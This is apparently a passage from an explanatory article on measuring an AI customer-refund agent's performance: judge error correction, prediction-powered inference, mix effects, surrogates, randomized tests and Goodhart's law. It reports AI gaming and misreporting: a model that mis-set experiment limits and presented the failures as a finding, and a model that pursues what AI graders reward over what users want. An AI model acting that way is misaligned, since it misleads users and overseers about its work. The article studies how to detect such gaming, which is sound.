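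A judge's error rates also differ between agents. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had LLM judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. With one judge, s − f was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the same error rates, the wrong model came out ahead with high confidence.

The same could happen when the shop updates its agent. Suppose the new version is no better but writes more persuasive replies, so the judge passes 45% of its bad cases instead of 30%. The reported rate rises from 81.2% to 84.4%. The old correction makes this false improvement larger, giving a rise from 78.7% to 83.6%. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before sharing them, which loses some of the savings from sharing.

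### Combining a few human ratings with many from a judge

*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, reaches the true rate without estimating s and f. The shop takes the judge's pass rate on many cases and subtracts the amount by which the judge was too generous on a small random sample that people also rated:

estimate = judge's rate on many cases − (judge's rate on sample − human rate on sample)

Suppose a specialist rates 200 of the 1,000 cases and passes 159 of them (79.5%), while the judge passes 164 of the same 200 (82.0%). The judge's pass rate is 2.5 points too high. If the judge passes 81.2% of the other 800 cases, subtracting 2.5 points gives an estimated pass rate of 78.7%.

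A refined version, PPI++, decides how far to trust the judge:

estimate = human rate on sample + λ × (judge's rate on many cases − judge's rate on sample)

If λ is 0, the judge has no influence, and if λ is 1, the formula is ordinary PPI. The best value depends on how closely the judge's ratings follow the human ratings and how many cases the judge and the humans have each rated. For the refund shop, the best value is about 0.57, which gives an estimate of 79.0%.

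Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* and proved that PPI is more precise than the direct correction when samples are large. Their formulas and those of Lee and colleagues give the following standard errors for the shop, in percentage points, when a specialist rates 200 random cases each time.

| Method | Judge rates 800 other cases | Judge rates 10,000 other cases |
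|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Direct correction | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| PPI | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| PPI++ | 2.3 | 2.1 |

The direct correction does worse than ignoring the judge. Even with unlimited labels from this judge, PPI++ would be only as precise as rating about 370 cases by hand, so the judge adds at most as much precision as 170 more human ratings. That may still be worthwhile if a specialist needs ten minutes per case, but a shop that wants a much more precise figure needs a better judge or more ratings from specialists.

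PPI depends on the human-rated cases resembling the rest. If the specialist rates only cases with complaints, or rates in December and applies the result in March, the estimate can be wrong. Lee and colleagues show that the direct correction still works after such a shift, as long as the judge's error rates on good and bad cases stay the same. That may not hold when the new cases are harder, since they may be harder to judge too. Rating a fresh random sample every week is safer than relying on either assumption.

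### When the total falls and every part improves

Even an accurate success rate can mislead managers when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the 1,000 cases so far came from week 1, and week 2 has more hard ones, such as returns of several items bought on different dates.

| Case type | Week 1 cases | Week 1 success | Week 2 cases | Week 2 success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 85.0% | 600 | 87.0% |
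| Hard | 200 | 53.5% | 400 | 56.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 78.7% | 1,000 | 74.6% |

The agent did better on both types, yet its overall rate fell by 4.1 points, an example of Simpson's paradox. To separate the causes, the shop can apply week 1's success rate for each type to week 2's cases. At those rates, the agent would have succeeded in 600 × 0.85 + 400 × 0.535 = 724 cases, or 72.4%. The harder mix therefore lowered the overall rate by 78.7 − 72.4 = 6.3 points, and better performance raised it by 74.6 − 72.4 = 2.2 points.

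The split depends slightly on the order. If the shop changes performance first and the mix second, it gets +2.1 for performance and −6.2 for the mix. Either order is fine as long as the shop uses the same one every week.

The mix effect is more certain than the performance effect. Its standard error is about 0.8 points, because the shop knows how many cases of each type it had and the two types clearly differ in difficulty. The performance effect has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so the 2.2-point improvement could easily be luck. The agent's performance did not cause the fall, but it is too early to conclude that the agent improved.

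Staff have to assign each case's type based on the request, before the agent starts. If they call a case hard because the agent struggled with it, failures will be counted in the hard group, and results for the easy group will improve even if the agent doesn't.

A change in how the shop measures performance can also look like a change in performance. If the shop starts using a new judge or rewords a unit in week 2, it should re-rate a sample of week 1's cases with the new judge or wording. The difference between the old and new ratings of those cases shows how much of the change comes from the measurement.

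### The record behind the figures

None of these calculations is possible if the shop keeps only weekly totals. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP04 Maintain feedback control loops for continuous improvement*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns against collecting user ratings without linking them to specific behavior or versions of the agent's instructions. It advises companies to store the type of problem, its severity and the affected component, and to compare the figures before and after each change. For the refund shop, a record of the headphones case might look like this:

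| Field | Entry | What the shop can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Case type | One item, one delivery date: easy | Separate mix from performance |
| Unit ratings | Pass, pass, fail, pass, pass | Count failures by unit |
| Cause | Approved 11 days after the limit | Decide what to fix |
| Outcome, rated separately | Bad: paid $80 it didn't owe | Check whether the units miss anything |
| Business result | No transfer, no repeat contact in 14 days | Compare ratings with company metrics |
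| Cost | $1 to run, $80 lost | Weight failures by cost |
| Versions | Agent 12, policy 3, rubric 4, judge 2 | Trace a change to what changed |
| Raters | Judge and specialist | Measure the judge's errors |
| Reason for human review | Random sample | Keep complaints out of the estimate |

The last field is easy to forget, but it matters because specialists will also review cases when a customer complains or a manager is curious. Those cases are useful for finding causes, but mixing them into the random sample would make the agent look worse than it is. The shop should also keep each trajectory so that it can rate old cases again when a standard changes.

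With such records, a manager who sees the cost per resolved case rise can trace the increase to a unit, then to a cause, and finally to the cases involved. A developer who fixes the date calculation can check whether policy failures fell only for the new version and only in the kinds of cases the fix should affect.

### Whether good scores predict good results

All of this assumes that passing the units is worth something to the business, and research on coding agents gives reason to check that. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems where automated tests check whether an agent's code change works. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of the software reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who wrote them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests.

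Some of this was ordinary disagreement between reviewers. The maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had adopted, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. The adjusted rates were still about 24 points below the agents' test scores, compared with about 35 points before the adjustment. The 68% is uncertain by about 7 points, which METR didn't include in its error margins, but that uncertainty is too small to explain the gap.

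Some rejected changes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. Many more of Claude 4 Opus's changes passed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but the share that was acceptable hardly rose. The newer model mostly replaced failing code with working code that maintainers still didn't want. A company that counted accepted changes would have seen little benefit from the higher test scores.

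METR's agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers can revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that a project's automated tests may also reject valid solutions because they were written for one particular change. METR looked for such cases and found them in only 1 of 27 problems.

Newer models have not closed the gap between meeting criteria and producing acceptable work. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own work, such as designing charts and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the criteria on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The criteria that a model meets may be the easy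 ones. For instance, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment in which 22% of the runs returned no answer because it had set their length limit too low. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead on Epoch's own tasks. An employer who relied on the index would have seen no reason to prefer either model.

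Average scores don't show when an agent's work becomes good enough to save people much labor. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A rise from 65% to 80% of criteria met may save an employer little if someone still has to check and repair everything. The last few points can save more because they can make checking unnecessary.

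The software around a model also affects how well an agent performs. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in one software environment and lost to it in another. The refund shop should therefore compare agents on its own cases, with its own tools.

### Surrogates and randomized tests

The shop may care most about whether customers are still buying from it a year later. It can't wait a year to evaluate every new version, so it needs a *surrogate outcome*, an early measure that stands in for a later one. In *The Surrogate Index*, Susan Athey and colleagues (2019) combine several early measures to predict the long-term result. They tested this on a job-training program in California and found that employment figures from the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the program's effect on employment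 over nine years.

The refund shop could use the unit ratings as its early measures. Suppose old records show that 60% of customers buy again within a year if all five units passed, compared with 45% of other customers. If a new version raises the share of cases in which all five units pass by 10 points, the predicted share of customers who buy again rises by 10% of the 15-point difference, or 1.5 points.

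The prediction is right only if the new version affects customers' loyalty through the units alone. If it also takes twenty minutes longer to answer, customers may leave even if every unit passes. The old records can also mislead, because customers with complicated returns may have been unhappier from the start, and the agent fails more of their cases. If so, some of the 15 points is due to the type of customer, and handling their cases better won't recover that part.

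A *randomized test* avoids that problem. The shop randomly assigns each customer to the old or new version of the agent, then compares the business results. Because the assignment is random, hard cases and unhappy customers end up in both groups about equally. The shop should randomize customers instead of cases, so that a returning customer doesn't get both versions.

Such tests need many customers when the effect is small. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop in repeat contacts from 9% to 8%, the shop needs about 12,000 customers in each group, which would take about half a year at 1,000 cases a week. With accurate ratings, detecting a 5-point rise in the success rate would require only about 1,000 customers in each group, or two weeks of cases. The shop can therefore use unit ratings as surrogates to decide most changes, and run a long test now and then to check that better ratings still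 lead to fewer repeat contacts.

After several such tests, the shop can check whether the versions that gained most on each unit also gained most on the business metric. If courtesy scores rise repeatedly and nothing else changes, courtesy may still be worth having, but the shop shouldn't expect it to improve the business metric.

A test also needs an agreed measure of success, which Ron Kohavi, who ran experiments at Microsoft, calls the *overall evaluation criterion*. It should respond during a test and still reflect what the company wants in the long run. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi et al., 2012) describes a bug that made Microsoft's search engine Bing return very poor results, yet looked like a success by two measures. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements.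 Kohavi and colleagues preferred to measure sessions per user, since satisfied people come back to search for other things.

The number of conversations a refund agent handles has the same defect, because an agent that confuses customers will have more conversations. A better measure for the shop would be the average cost per customer over 30 days, including the cost of failures, staff time and repeat contacts. The shop would also need to limit how many customers the agent wrongly refuses a refund, because those refusals lower the 30-day cost.

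### Scores as targets

A measure that works well in a test can stop working once somebody's bonus or contract depends on it, a problem often called Goodhart's law. A vendor that charges per resolution earns nothing when its agent sends a customer to a person, so it has a reason to make reaching a person difficult. Some customers will then give up, and each of them counts as resolved after going long enough without replying.

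The shop's own staff can game unit scores in similar ways. In week 1, they could raise the success rate from 78.7% to 85% by having the agent transfer every hard case, but 107 customers whose cases the agent would have handled correctly would then have to wait for an employee. A developer could also have the agent close every case with "We have dealt with your request", which never contradicts the payment log but gives the customer no information. An agent trained on the scores may learn such tricks without anyone intending it, as reward gaming in training shows. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else.

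One defense is to pair each target with a figure that gets worse when people cheat. The shop can pair the resolution rate with repeat contacts through any channel, including phone calls and new chats. It can pair the success rate with the share of cases transferred. Kathy Baxter of Salesforce, quoted in the company's *Your AI Agent Needs a Performance Review. Here's How to Give One*, likewise recommends checking whether closed cases reopen. She calls an agent that gets the right result by the wrong process "a liability", and also recommends checking what sources and reasoning the agent used.

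It also helps if the people who gain from a higher score don't control how the shop measures it. Someone other than the vendor and the development team should define what counts as a resolution, approve changes to the units and choose which cases the specialists review. Developers can see most ratings, which they need to find faults, but they shouldn't see the random sample for human review until the results are in.

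That sample gives the most direct warning of gaming. In the example, the judge passed 82.0% of the sampled cases and the specialist passed 79.5%. If the judge's pass rate rises to 88% after the shop makes it a target, while the specialist's stays near 80%, the agent has learned to satisfy the judge. If both rates rise but repeat contacts don't fall, the five units probably no longer cover the problems customers come back about.
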